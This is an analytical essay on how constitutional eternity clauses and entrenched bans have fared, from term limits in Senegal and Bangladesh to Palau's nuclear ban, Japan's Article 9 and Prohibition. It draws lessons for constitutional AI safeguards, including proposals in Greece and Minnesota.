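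Another, older constitutional grievance was that the 2011 amendment had abolished caretaker governments. Several parties and civil society groups criticized the move, according to the news agency UNB. The opposition boycotted the elections of 2014 and 2024 and rejected the result in 2018. But Article 7B did not name the provisions on caretaker governments, so parliament could probably have restored them if Hasina's party, which controlled it, had been willing. The eternity clause therefore looks incidental to the uprising, though it was one of many signs that the party did not expect to lose power.

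The clause mattered more afterwards, because it stood in the way of lawful reform. Some of Hasina's opponents wanted an entirely new constitution. The High Court Division of the Supreme Court of Bangladesh began hearing a challenge to the 2011 amendment on 30 October 2024, less than three months after Hasina fled, and voided Articles 7A and 7B that December. In November, before the court ruled, an adviser to the interim government announced that officials had taken down the constitutionally protected portrait of Hasina's father in the presidential palace.

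The judges found procedural flaws in the whole 2011 amendment but declined to void all of it, according to the Dhaka Courier. They removed the clause, which made it possible to reform the existing constitution instead of replacing it. Most of the main parties signed a list of proposed reforms, the July Charter, in October 2025, and the government called a referendum on it for the day of the general election in February 2026. The constitution of 1972 remained in force.

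In Bangladesh, a court may therefore have prevented an eternity clause from bringing down the constitution. But judges had also left the clause alone for thirteen years and struck it down once its sponsor had gone. If one party entrenches an AI safeguard without the others, drafters should expect the others to look for a way to remove it when they take power.

### Where the rules held

Macky Sall, Senegal's president in 2024, defeated Wade in 2012 after promising to respect term limits. In 2016 his government won a referendum on amendments that made the length of the presidential term and the number of consecutive terms unamendable. Sall considered running for a third term but announced in July 2023 that he would not.

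On 3 February 2024, three weeks before the presidential election, Sall postponed it by decree. Parliament then passed a constitutional law that moved the vote to 15 December and kept him in office until his successor took over. On 15 February the Constitutional Council struck down both the decree and the law, partly because the law would have extended the presidential term, whose length the constitution does not allow to be amended. Sall accepted the decision. He later proposed holding the vote in June, after the end of his term, and the Council rejected that too. The election took place on 24 March, the opposition candidate Bassirou Diomaye Faye won, and Sall left office on 2 April.

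The clause mattered in Senegal because the postponement was a constitutional law, and the Council had previously declined to review such laws. The clause had itself been added by amendment, so Senegal is a counterexample to the view that clauses added this way cannot bind later amenders. But Sall was a weaker test than Bukele because he had already given up on a third term, young people had protested for years, and the courts had kept some independence.

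Mauritania's constitution also makes the two-term limit unamendable, and President Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz stepped down in 2019 although members of his party had petitioned for a change. Cases like this are easy to overlook because nothing dramatic happens, but they make eternity clauses look somewhat better than a list of crises does.

Chile tried twice to replace its constitution and failed both times. The constitution dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, though later governments amended it heavily. It had no eternity clause, but many important changes required large supermajorities in Congress. After huge protests in 2019, 78% of voters chose in October 2020 to write a new one. An elected convention dominated by the left wrote the first draft, which 62% of voters rejected on 4 September 2022. A council dominated by the right wrote the second, which 56% rejected on 17 December 2023.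 The old constitution stayed in force, including a clause on brain activity that Congress had added in 2021.

Chile also made amendment easier in August 2022, when Congress lowered the required majority to four sevenths of its members. This may have weakened the case for replacing the constitution, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the two drafts' unpopularity.

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador lacked the votes in Congress to amend the constitution, which contained no procedure for its own replacement. He proposed a constituent assembly to voters, who approved it overwhelmingly. Versteeg and colleagues point out that writing a new constitution was easier for Correa than amending the old one. On 16 November 2025 President Daniel Noboa asked voters for another assembly, to replace the constitution that Correa's had written, and about 62% voted no. Voters also refused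 to lift the constitution's ban on foreign military bases, which Noboa had presented as an obstacle to fighting organized crime.

The model that treats the difficulty of replacing a constitution as fixed therefore needs correction. A president may be able to force a replacement through when the opposition boycotts the vote and the police break up protests, as in Congo. In a competitive election, replacement is risky because voters can reject a draft for reasons unrelated to the clause its sponsors want to remove. In a country like Chile, an unpopular AI safeguard would probably survive attempts to replace the constitution, but it would be less safe from amendment or loose interpretation.

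### The three tests applied

The table applies the three tests of survival to the main cases. The second column shows whether the ban on amendment is still in the text, and the third shows whether it stopped the conduct it was meant to prevent.

| Case | Text of the ban | Effect on conduct | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger, 2009 | Removed, restored in 2010 | Did not stop Tandja | Replaced |
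| Congo-Brazzaville, 2015 | Removed | Did not stop Sassou Nguesso | Replaced |
| Guinea, 2020 | Lost with the old constitution | Did not stop Condé | Replaced |
| Honduras, 2015 | Survived | Did not stop re-election | Survived |
| El Salvador, 2025 | Survived | Did not stop indefinite re-election | Survived |
| Bangladesh, 2011–2024 | Struck down | Little tested before 2024 | Survived |
| Senegal, 2024 | Survived | Stopped the postponement | Survived |

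The clauses in Honduras and El Salvador pass two tests but fail the most important one. They appear to have survived if one reads only the constitutional texts. In El Salvador, the constitution still forbids amending a principle that the legislature has stripped of its substance.

Leaders' control of the judges explains the pattern better than the wording of the clauses does. Bukele had replaced the judges before he needed a ruling from them, and the Congolese court approved its president's plan. Judges in Niger lost their jobs for resisting, while those in Senegal succeeded against a president who was willing to leave. Radujko reaches a similar conclusion about French-speaking Africa, that an unamendable limit gives judges a good argument for resisting but doesn't make them willing to resist.

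### Presidents, companies and armies

A term limit is about as clear as a constitutional rule can be, yet judges have read "two terms" or "no re-election" as allowing further terms. They would find it much easier to interpret a vague clause on "human control" of AI as allowing what it was meant to prevent.

Term limits also have a deadline that the opposition can prepare for. Companies and agencies, by contrast, could breach an AI safeguard gradually, in data centers where nobody outside could see it. Popular resistance, which stopped most of the failed attempts in the study, would be much harder to organize, partly because testing standards rarely provoke mass protest.

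Presidential term limits also have support from rivals that AI safeguards usually lack. Ambitious politicians in a president's own party often want the limit enforced because they want the job, and in Zambia and Nigeria the president's party blocked a third term. Obeying an AI safeguard rarely opens a position for someone else. A company might want its competitors to follow a safeguard, but all of them could gain if it disappeared.

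In other ways an industry is a weaker opponent than a president. A term limit threatens a president with the loss of power and perhaps prosecution. A licensing rule costs an AI company money, and the company can pay, move some of its work abroad or lobby for an exemption. A company also can't dismiss judges or call a referendum without the government's help. Companies are therefore unlikely to overturn a constitution over a safeguard. They are more likely to seek a favorable ruling, as Ortega did, and courts' record in such cases is not encouraging.

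Rules against a government's own use of AI are much closer to term limits. A ban on using AI to monitor the opposition would directly block a ruler's ambitions, and the ruler who most wanted to break it would often control the courts. Rulers also control military programs and can keep them secret. The opposition may want AI weapons too, so a government could break a ban on those weapons with broad public support, which Tandja never had.

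Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that presidents are more likely to obey a rule that makes them leave for a while than one that excludes them forever, because they can hope to return. Similarly, a constitution could suspend a dangerous kind of AI system for a fixed period and let its developers apply again afterwards, which would give them less reason to attack the rule itself. The risk is that a leader keeps power during the break, as Vladimir Putin did when he left the Russian presidency in 2008, governed through a stand-in for four years, and came back.

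## Constitutional limits on dangerous technologies and armed force

A few constitutions restrict a technology or a type of weapon, rather than an officeholder as term limits do. These rules are the closest precedents for AI safeguards in subject matter. All the rules below can be amended, so they are evidence about ordinary entrenchment rather than eternity clauses.

The cases below also can't show how often such rules succeed. They were chosen because their rules resemble AI safeguards, and most are well known because people fought over them. Cases that caused little conflict are easy to miss. Austria, for example, has had a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants since 1999, and it has met little resistance at home.

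### Palau's nuclear ban

Palau is a group of Pacific islands that the United States administered for the United Nations after the Second World War. In 1979 about 92% of its voters approved a constitution with a nuclear ban, and the constitution came into force in 1981. Article XIII, as published in the Constitute Project's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)* (1981), bans the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, nuclear power plants or their waste in Palau. An exception needs three quarters of the votes cast in a referendum on that specific question. Article II set the same threshold for any treaty that allowed such weapons into Palau.

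An amendment to the constitution needs only a simple majority of the votes nationwide, plus approval in three quarters of the states. Making one exception to the ban therefore took 75% of voters, but changing that requirement might have taken far fewer.

The pressure came from the Compact of Free Association, the agreement under which Palau was to become self-governing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Palau Islanders Vote an End To Last UN Trust Territory* put the economic aid at about $450 million. In return, the United States would take charge of Palau's defense, have access to land in a crisis, and be allowed to open two bases. It promised not to store nuclear weapons there but insisted on the right to bring in ships and aircraft that could carry them, without confirming or denying that they did.

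Palauans voted on the Compact eight times.

| Date | Question | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | Compact | 62.1% |
| September 1984 | Compact | 67.1% |
| February 1986 | Compact | 72.2% |
| December 1986 | Compact | 66.0% |
| June 1987 | Compact | 67.6% |
| 4 August 1987 | Amendment to lower the threshold | 73.3%, later voided |
| 21 August 1987 | Compact | 73.0% |
| February 1990 | Compact | 60.8% |
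| November 1992 | Amendment to lower the threshold | 62.4% |
| November 1993 | Compact | 68.4% |

Palau's courts enforced the constitution's nuclear limits for years. After the third vote on the Compact, judges ruled that 72.19% approval was not enough to pass it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Not Enough Voters Approved Pact With U.S., Palau Tribunal Rules*. According to a letter from one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, published by the United Nations (1986), the court also found that three sections of the Compact violated the nuclear provisions.

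The government then tried to lower the threshold by amendment. The amendment won 73.3% of the vote in August 1987, and 73% of voters approved the Compact less than three weeks later. Opponents sued, withdrew the case during a wave of intimidation that included the killing of an anti-nuclear lawyer's father, and later sued again. The Supreme Court voided the amendment because the legislation behind it had not received the required three-quarters vote in each house.

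In 1992 supporters of the Compact used a popular initiative instead and won with 62.4% of the vote, a smaller share than in 1987. The amendment exempted only the Compact from the ban, left the 75% requirement in force "for all other purposes", and will lapse if the Compact ever stops conflicting with the constitution. A simple majority could then approve the Compact, and did so in November 1993. Palau became independent in October 1994, eight years after the compacts of the neighboring Marshall Islands and Micronesia took effect.

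Sources disagree about how far the United States forced this outcome. The advocacy group Cultural Survival said that in one campaign, most of a $275,000 American grant went to setting up headquarters for the "Yes" side, and an education official closed the public schools and required teachers to campaign for the Compact. Nuclear Monitor's *Palau* (1994), from an anti-nuclear group, accused Washington of pressing for one referendum after another. Hinck's *The Republic of Palau and the United States* blamed the delay in Palau's sovereignty on an American refusal to accept the nuclear provisions. The official American view, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Title 48—Territories and Insular Possessions*, is that the 1993 vote, which the United Nations observed, was "a sovereign act of self-determination".

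Opponents also alleged coercion in court. In a 1994 judgment (available on PacLII), Palau's Supreme Court noted that they had presented no evidence of it at the decisive stage. The judgment describes a 1992 law that barred Palau from holding another vote on the Compact until the United States responded favorably to requests for changes, so Palauan politicians were bargaining too.

Both accounts could be right. Palauans probably voted freely in 1993, but the United States had decided what they could vote on. It could also wait out failed referendums because another could always be held, whereas one defeat for the ban's supporters would settle the matter for decades.

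The three tests of survival give mixed results for Palau's nuclear ban. Its text remains, with an exemption, and so does the constitution. The ban delayed the Compact for a decade and still applies to nuclear power plants, waste and other countries' weapons. But it does very little to restrain the navy of the United States, the country most likely to bring nuclear weapons to Palau. A small country that banned certain military AI systems could face the same problem with an ally whose protection it needed.

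### Swiss moratoria and limits on human genetics

Swiss citizens can put a constitutional amendment to the voters and cantons by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. Opponents of several technologies have used this procedure to ban some practices and pause others.

On 23 September 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, 54.5% of Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on licenses for new nuclear plants. The same day, only 47.1% supported phasing out nuclear power. The time limit seems to have won over voters who wanted to stop building plants but were unwilling to give up the existing ones, and without them neither measure would have passed.

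Nobody built a plant during those ten years, but there was little interest in building one. A consortium had already abandoned its plan for a plant at Kaiseraugst in 1988 after long protests. The government let two existing plants raise their output during the moratorium, which the clause did not forbid. The clause expired on schedule in 2000, and in 2003 voters rejected another moratorium, with 58.4% voting against.

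The pause later returned as an ordinary statute. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the government turned against new plants, and in 2017 voters approved an energy law that has banned them since 2018. In August 2025 the government proposed lifting that ban. Unlike the constitutional moratorium, which ran its full term and expired without dispute, the statute has no end date but lasts only as long as parliament continues to support it.

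On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters and every canton approved a five-year constitutional ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops and keeping GM farm animals, against the advice of the government and parliament. Scientists could still run field trials, and importers could still sell approved GM food and feed. When the constitutional ban expired in 2010, parliament extended it by statute. It has kept doing so, most recently until the end of 2030, and the policy has now lasted more than twenty years.

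Economic interests probably explain much of the difference. Swiss farmers sell expensive food to customers who prefer it without genetic modification, and few of them stood to gain from the modified crops available. The moratorium gave them a selling point to defend, which is the kind of functional entrenchment Levinson and Sachs describe. This entrenchment may be weakening, because newer gene-editing methods could produce plants that farmers want. In 2025 the government proposed a separate law to allow some of these plants.

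The Swiss limits on human genetics have no expiry date. In 1992, 73.8% of voters approved an article that bans human cloning, changes to the genes of embryos and reproductive cells, surrogacy, and trade in embryos. The article also contained a technical rule that doctors could develop only as many eggs into embryos outside the body as they could implant immediately.

This last rule caused most of the trouble, because doctors who want to test embryos for a serious hereditary disease need several to choose from. Couples therefore went abroad for the test. On 14 June 2015, 61.9% of voters approved an amendment to the article allowing as many embryos as medically assisted reproduction requires. Parliament set a maximum of twelve in a statute, which voters approved a year later.

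The amendment left the bans on cloning and on altering embryos' genes alone. Both have remained in force since the invention of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that made such alterations far easier. Their survival is some of the better evidence for writing principles into a constitution and leaving numbers to legislation, although the bans have been easy to keep because most Swiss people find cloning repellent and no Swiss industry depends on it.

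### Japan's Article 9

Article 9 of Japan's constitution is one of the strictest constitutional limits on armed force. Its first paragraph renounces war "forever", and its second bars Japan from ever keeping an army, navy, air force or any other "war potential" (official translation, Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, *The Constitution of Japan*, 1946). Amending it requires the support of two thirds of all members of each house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, and then a majority of voters in a referendum. Japan has never amended this constitution.

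The article dates from the American occupation. The Law Library of Congress' *Japan* (2015) recounts that General Douglas MacArthur's instructions for the new constitution renounced war even for Japan's own security. Charles Kades, who led the drafting, thought the part about Japan's own security was unrealistic and removed it. The deletion left room for an argument about self-defense that continues today.

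MacArthur was also the first to need that room, when the Korean War broke out in 1950 and he ordered Japan to set up a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men (ISDP, *Amending Japan’s Pacifist Constitution*, 2018). By 1954 the reserve had become the Self-Defense Forces, which now have destroyers, fighter jets and submarines. Successive governments have argued that a country keeps its natural right to defend itself, and that "war potential" means only forces much larger than the minimum needed for defense. The Law Library reports that most constitutional scholars disagree and read the second paragraph as ruling out any standing military.

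Japan's courts have mostly avoided intervening in disputes over Article 9. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that the article does not remove the right of self-defense, and it was reluctant to review such political questions unless a violation was obvious. *Constitutional Stability in Japan Not Due to Popular Approval* argues that this restraint, together with open wording elsewhere in the constitution, let governments interpret the text themselves and made formal amendment unnecessary.

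For decades, Japanese governments accepted that Japan could use force only if it was attacked. On 1 July 2014, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet changed this by its own decision, without a parliamentary vote or a referendum. The *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation* (2014) also allows Japan to use force when a country with which it has close relations is attacked, on three conditions. The attack must threaten Japan's survival and pose a clear danger of overturning its people's rights, there must be no other appropriate way to repel it, and Japan must use no more force than necessary.

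The cabinet insisted that it was keeping the "basic logic" of a government statement from 1972 and merely applying it to a more dangerous world. It cited the spread of missiles, shifts in the balance of power and rapid technological change. A government could easily use the same reasoning to relax a constitutional ban on autonomous weapons.

The reinterpretation met resistance. Komeito (2015), a party then in coalition with Abe's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), takes credit for keeping the change within the constitution's pacifist principles, and Abe did give up the idea of defending other countries for their own sake. The coalition talks thus produced some of the compromise that an amendment would have required, but the opposition and the voters had no part in them. In 2015 the government presented bills to put the decision into law. By 12 June, 225 constitutional scholars had signed a declaration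 calling the bills unconstitutional, according to *Japan's Proposed National Security Legislation* (2015). Parliament passed them that September. *Japan's Security Policy* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the debate at more than 200 hours.

Within weeks, the Tokyo District Court dismissed the first two lawsuits challenging Japan's security laws without a hearing. The Japan Times' *Tokyo District Court rejects two lawsuits challenging security laws* (2015) reported that the court dismissed them because the plaintiffs wanted an abstract ruling on the laws' constitutionality. A plaintiff who cannot show a concrete injury has little hope of enforcing Article 9 in court.

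Article 9 of Japan's constitution does have some effect. Japan has not fought a war since 1945, and *Fundamental Concepts of National Defense* (2014) still rules out intercontinental missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers because they would exceed the minimum that defense requires. But the government decides what that minimum is, and it keeps expanding it. In 2022 it adopted a policy of acquiring missiles that can strike bases in enemy territory. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling coalition to discuss year-end security policy revision* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the ruling parties were planning talks on nuclear-powered submarines and on the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, which is a long-standing policy rather than part of the constitution.

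Formal revision of Japan's constitution is closer in late 2026 than ever, but still uncertain. The LDP under Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae won two thirds of the lower house by itself in the February 2026 election (Sakaiya, *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, 2026). In the upper house, the LDP and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, lack even a majority, so they would need opposition votes (Jiji Press, *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On*, 2026). Takaichi wants a proposal "in sight" by the party's convention in February 2027.

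The two ruling parties also disagree about what to propose. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the LDP would keep Article 9 as it is and add a new article mentioning the Self-Defense Forces. The Japan Innovation Party would delete Article 9's second paragraph and provide for a national defense force. According to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), an LDP member told a parliamentary commission on 4 November that it was "extremely abnormal" that voters had never been consulted on revision, while opposition members said the public had other priorities. About 14,000 people had demonstrated against revision outside parliament the day before.

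Sakaiya finds it paradoxical that voters broadly support a stronger military but do not share the LDP's view that Article 9 needs amending. One likely reason is that reinterpretation has already given the government most of what an amendment would. The LDP's draft amendment would largely confirm what already exists. If governments had enforced Article 9 literally, it would have faced far more determined attempts to amend it, probably starting in the 1950s.

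Article 9 thus passes the first and third tests. It only partly passes the second, whether it constrains conduct, and by a smaller margin each decade. The worrying part for an AI safeguard is that the government bound by the ban also decided what the ban meant, and loosened it over time.

### American Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" for drinking, but not drinking itself. The states finished ratifying it on 16 January 1919, and it took effect a year later. It is the best example of a rule that passed one of the world's hardest amendment procedures with enormous support and then lost that support within a generation.

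Repealing the Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition, looked nearly impossible. Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who had sponsored the amendment, said in 1930 that repeal had as much chance as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Repeal needed the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and 36 of the 48 states, so thirteen dry states could have blocked it.

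By then millions of people were breaking the law. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption initially fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. The ban therefore reduced drinking more than its reputation suggests. But small producers could make alcohol almost anywhere, smugglers brought it in from Canada and the Caribbean, and the profits paid for bribes and gang wars. Some states stopped helping to enforce the ban. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923 and left the work to a small force of federal agents.

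The Great Depression hastened the end of Prohibition, because governments needed the tax revenue and workers needed the jobs that legal brewing would bring. The Eighteenth Amendment did not define "intoxicating", and a 1919 statute had set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In March 1933, before repeal was complete, Congress legalized beer of up to 3.2% by treating it as not intoxicating. This informal change by statute shows a drawback of leaving definitions to the legislature, since a later legislature can narrow a constitutional ban by redefining its terms.

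Congress proposed the repeal of Prohibition on 20 February 1933 and sent it to elected state conventions instead of the state legislatures, where rural, dry districts had too many seats. The US constitution allows either route, but this is the only amendment the states have ratified by convention. Most candidates for delegate had declared for or against repeal, and those for repeal won nearly three quarters of the votes. The Twenty-first Amendment was ratified on 5 December 1933, under ten months after Congress proposed it and just under fourteen years after Prohibition took effect.

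Prohibition failed the first test outright and the second gradually. The constitution was never in danger, perhaps because repeal was possible. If repeal had been impossible, Americans would hardly have overthrown their government over alcohol. They would more likely have gone on raising the permitted strength of beer, and then perhaps of wine, until the ban had no practical effect.

### Brain data in Chile and maize in Mexico

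In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information derived from it, which advocates call neurorights. It needed a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and passed easily because almost no one in Chile sold brain-reading devices. It has had less time to succeed or fail than older constitutional limits.

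The clause soon reached the courts. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset that records the brain's electrical activity from the American company Emotiv. Under its terms, users without a paid license could not keep their recordings private, and the company could keep using the data for research after a customer closed their account. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device before anyone sold it in Chile.

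Chile's parliament had not yet passed the detailed law that the amendment calls for, so the ruling shows that judges can apply a general principle about technology without such a law. But the judges also relied on existing privacy and research rules, and might well have reached the same result under those alone. Emotiv is also a small company with little reason to fight over one customer's data. The clause has survived two attempts to replace the whole constitution, but neither attempt was related to it.

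In March 2025, Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of genetically modified maize. The amendment declares maize an element of national identity and requires growers to keep it free of genetic modification, such as the transfer of genes between species. Amending the constitution requires the votes of two thirds of the members present in each house of Congress and the approval of a majority of state legislatures. President Claudia Sheinbaum's coalition could meet both requirements by itself, and a future coalition as large could remove the ban just as easily.

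The wording reflects American pressure. Mexico had earlier restricted GM maize in tortillas and planned to phase it out of animal feed. The United States, which sells Mexico large amounts of maize, challenged these measures under the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement, and a panel ruled against Mexico in December 2024. Mexico withdrew the restrictions and then put only the planting ban into its constitution. The ban changed little in practice, because a court order had blocked commercial planting since 2013. Imports continue, but the authorities must assess other uses of GM maize for risks.

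### What the rules have in common and where they differ

The table leaves out the third test because every one of these constitutions survived.

| Rule | Type | Foreign pressure | Economic or security stakes | Could others see a breach? | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palau, nuclear materials | Ban with a 75% exception | Very strong | High | Hardly, aboard foreign warships | Exemption for the Compact |
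| Switzerland, nuclear plants | Ten-year pause | Little | Moderate | Easily | Expired on schedule |
| Switzerland, GM crops | Five-year pause | Little | Low | With laboratory tests | Continued by statute |
| Switzerland, human genetics | Bans and a technical rule | Little | Low | Mostly, in licensed clinics | Technical rule loosened, bans kept |
| Japan, armed forces | Ban | Strong | High | Yes, but its meaning was disputed | Reinterpreted |
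| United States, alcohol | Ban | Little | High | Often | Repealed |
| Chile, brain data | Principle | Little | Low | Only by checking terms and data use | Applied by a court |
| Mexico, GM maize | Ban on planting | Strong, over imports | Low for planting | With laboratory tests | In force |

The bans that have held in full were mostly easy to obey. Swiss farmers did not want GM crops, and Mexican farmers could not legally plant GM maize anyway. Where a ban became a burden, in Palau, Japan and the United States, people adopted an exemption, reinterpreted the ban or repealed it. This is discouraging for constitutional limits on AI, because AI is likely to become more valuable with time. Bans can still have some effect when people oppose them, though. Palau's lasted through seven votes and a decade of pressure from a superpower, and Article 9 still affects which weapons Japan buys.

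A country's courts can strike down its government's agreements, as Palau's did, but they can't order a foreign government to stop pressing for them. In both Palau and Japan, the pressure came from the United States, which also guaranteed their defense. Mexico avoided a direct conflict by applying its ban to its own farmers but not to American exports. A country that relied on foreign companies for its AI systems might do the same, restricting its own small developers while importing the models that worried it most.

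Unlike the bans, the pauses did what their drafters promised. A pause is also less demanding, since the rule only has to last five or ten years. One of the two Swiss moratoria lapsed because there was no majority to renew it, while Parliament extended the other because farmers and consumers still supported it, so the expiry date itself explains neither outcome.

A constitutional limit seems easier to enforce when outsiders can see a breach, but visibility helps only if the public and the courts agree that it is a breach and want to stop it. Switzerland's nuclear moratorium was easy to enforce because nobody can secretly build a nuclear power plant there. Japan's Self-Defense Forces are also visible, but people disagreed about what the constitution's words meant. In the United States, people knew where to buy alcohol during Prohibition, but too many of them were breaking the law for it to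 be enforced effectively.

There are only eight rules, and they differ in at least four ways, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered most. For example, the stakes and the foreign pressure were both high in Palau and Japan, and both low for most of the Swiss rules.

Some AI systems would be easier to detect than others. Training one of the largest models takes a data center that uses as much electricity as a city, which inspectors could find about as easily as a power plant. A smaller model can run on an office computer, so a ban on running one would be harder to enforce, more like Prohibition. If a military refused to disclose which of its weapons choose their own targets, a constitutional court would be in the same position as Palau, which had a rule that applied to visiting ships but no way to learn what they carried.

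## AI clauses proposed for constitutions

Palau, Japan and Switzerland wrote their constitutional limits for older technologies. Greece could be among the first countries to add a rule about AI to a national constitution, if enough members of its next parliament agree.

### Greece's proposed sentence

In February 2026 Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced a broad revision of the Greek constitution that would cover AI. He asked MPs from his conservative party, New Democracy, for ideas in a letter of 2 February, and three months later the party circulated a list of 30 provisions, The Press Project reported. The item on AI is one sentence. In the English version that Newsday carried, AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", in a way that reduces its risks and makes full use of its advantages.

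New Democracy filed its proposals on 2 June with the signatures of 155 members, according to Simits (2026) in *New Democracy submits constitutional revision proposals to Parliament*. The proposals covered 33 articles by the time parliament debated them in July.

On 27 July, most of the proposals won between 158 and 161 votes in the 300-seat Greek parliament (Μπαζαίος, 2026, *Βουλή*, on the news site Lykavitos). A second vote on 16 September produced the same range (Victoratos, 2026, *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*). None of the proposals reached the 180 votes that would have made the next stage easy. In a column published two days after the first vote, Παλλήκαρης (2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*) complained that parliament had rushed the AI article through, that hardly anyone had noticed, and that the parties showed no trace of agreement on it.

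### What Article 110 requires

Article 110 of the Greek constitution requires two successive parliaments to vote on every revision. At least 50 members must propose a revision. The sitting parliament then votes twice, at least a month apart, on which provisions to open for revision, and the next parliament decides what those provisions will say. One parliament must approve by at least 180 votes, and the other by at least 151. The government's proposals got more than 151 votes but fewer than 180, so each now needs 180 in the next parliament, which Greeks must elect by the summer of 2027.

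This rule gives opposition parties a reason to withhold their votes even from changes they like. PASOK, a center-left party, voted "present", effectively abstaining, on the articles it thought needed revising. On the article about private universities, for example, 160 members voted yes and 38 voted present. If those 38 had voted yes, the next government could have written the new text with 151 votes. Μπαζαίος points out that it will instead need support from at least one opposition party on every provision. Parties may therefore change the AI sentence considerably before adopting it, or drop it in a bargain over something else.

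Article 110 also contains an eternity clause. It protects the parliamentary republic and certain provisions listed by number, including those on the value of the human being, equality before the law, personal liberty, freedom of conscience and the separation of powers. Two paragraphs of Article 5 are on the list. The AI sentence would probably become Article 5B, which the list would not cover, so a later parliament could remove it by the ordinary amendment procedure.

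That could take years because Greece must wait five years between constitutional revisions. It completed the last one in November 2019. If the next parliament finished its work in late 2027, there could be no further revision until late 2032. The wait applies to the whole constitution, so if the AI sentence failed while other proposals passed, its supporters would also have to wait. Five years is a long time in AI, and ChatGPT did not yet exist in December 2021.

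### The arguments over the sentence

Papadopoulos (2026) reported in *Greek prime minister pushes for constitutional reform* that Mitsotakis presented the revision as a duty to the next generation and called for a constitution "that keeps pace with our times". Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, told state radio that AI affects all human rights in daily life. Some Greek constitutional experts say that a few private technology platforms now hold enough data and power to escape effective public oversight, according to Newsday.

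These are good reasons to regulate AI, but it is unclear what the proposed clause would do. It gives nobody a right to sue, names no authority and forbids nothing in particular. Because it mentions both the risks and the advantages of AI, a citizen could cite it against a careless welfare algorithm, and a company could cite it against a law that delayed its product.

Konstantinos Komaitis, a digital governance specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in To Vima that vague references to AI would be only symbolic. He wants the Greek constitution to impose duties that people can enforce. In his view, citizens should be able to challenge a decision in which AI played a part, and a human official should answer for it. Independent bodies should be able to audit the AI systems the state uses, the state should prevent algorithmic bias, and human judgment should prevail in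 life-changing decisions. He is especially worried about systems that private companies build and run for the state from abroad, or even from outside the EU.

Komaitis is right about the Greek sentence, though some vague clauses are useful. A court has already enforced Chile's clause on brain activity, which is nearly as general. But the Chilean clause at least names something to protect, whereas anyone could claim that almost any AI policy serves freedom and prosperity. The Greek sentence would very likely stay in the constitution, because nobody would gain much by removing it, but it is quite unlikely to constrain anyone.

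The political scientist Dimitra Mareta (2026) objects to the revision as a whole. In *Greece is revising its constitution*, she argues that it writes the governing party's program into the constitution, and that it advanced with votes from far-right independents while the other parties rejected it. She mainly criticizes the proposals on civil servants' job security and permanent fiscal balance, and AI is a small part of her case. The 180-vote requirement answers some of her complaint, because New Democracy cannot adopt anything alone unless it wins 180 seats. Still, her argument suggests that people who have no quarrel with an AI safeguard may come to see it as partisan if it is proposed alongside one party's policies on taxes and universities.

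European law is a further constraint. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets common rules for AI systems, and member states may not add their own restrictions on developing, selling or using them unless the act permits it. The EU's Court of Justice holds that EU law prevails even over national constitutions, although several national courts, including Germany's, accept this only with reservations. So Greek judges could not easily use the sentence to demand stricter tests for commercial models than the EU does. They would have more freedom in military and national security matters, which the act leaves out, but courts are most reluctant to overrule a government on those matters.

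### Minnesota's free-speech amendment

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026) proposed a narrower change. It would have added a sentence to the state constitution's guarantee of free speech to specify that the right "does not apply to artificial intelligence". The bill would have put the amendment to voters at the November 2026 general election.

Senator Erin Maye Quade, one of its sponsors, had in mind the case of a Florida teenager who died by suicide. A lawsuit claimed that a chatbot had played an active part in the death, and Character.AI, the company behind the chatbot, replied that the First Amendment to the US constitution protected its output as speech. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that a federal court rejected that defense and the parties later settled. Maye Quade wanted to stop companies from making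 the same argument under Minnesota's constitution.

Critics thought the wording would reach much further. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued that AI is a tool for writing and research, like a printing press or a camera, and that people who build and use it keep their rights. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to using a state constitution to restrict freedom instead of expanding it. In *Cato Expert* (2026), he also warned that people get less practice in governing themselves as law shapes more of daily life.

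The two sides agree that a chatbot is not a speaker with rights of its own, but they disagree about how the amendment would affect the people who make or use one. The text does not make clear whether it only denies rights to software or also covers whatever people produce with AI. The first reading would change almost nothing, because no court has treated a program as a citizen. The second would remove the state constitution's protection from someone who used a chatbot to draft a leaflet against the governor. The sponsors could have addressed their concern with much less risk by denying the free-speech defense to companies sued over their products and keeping it for users.

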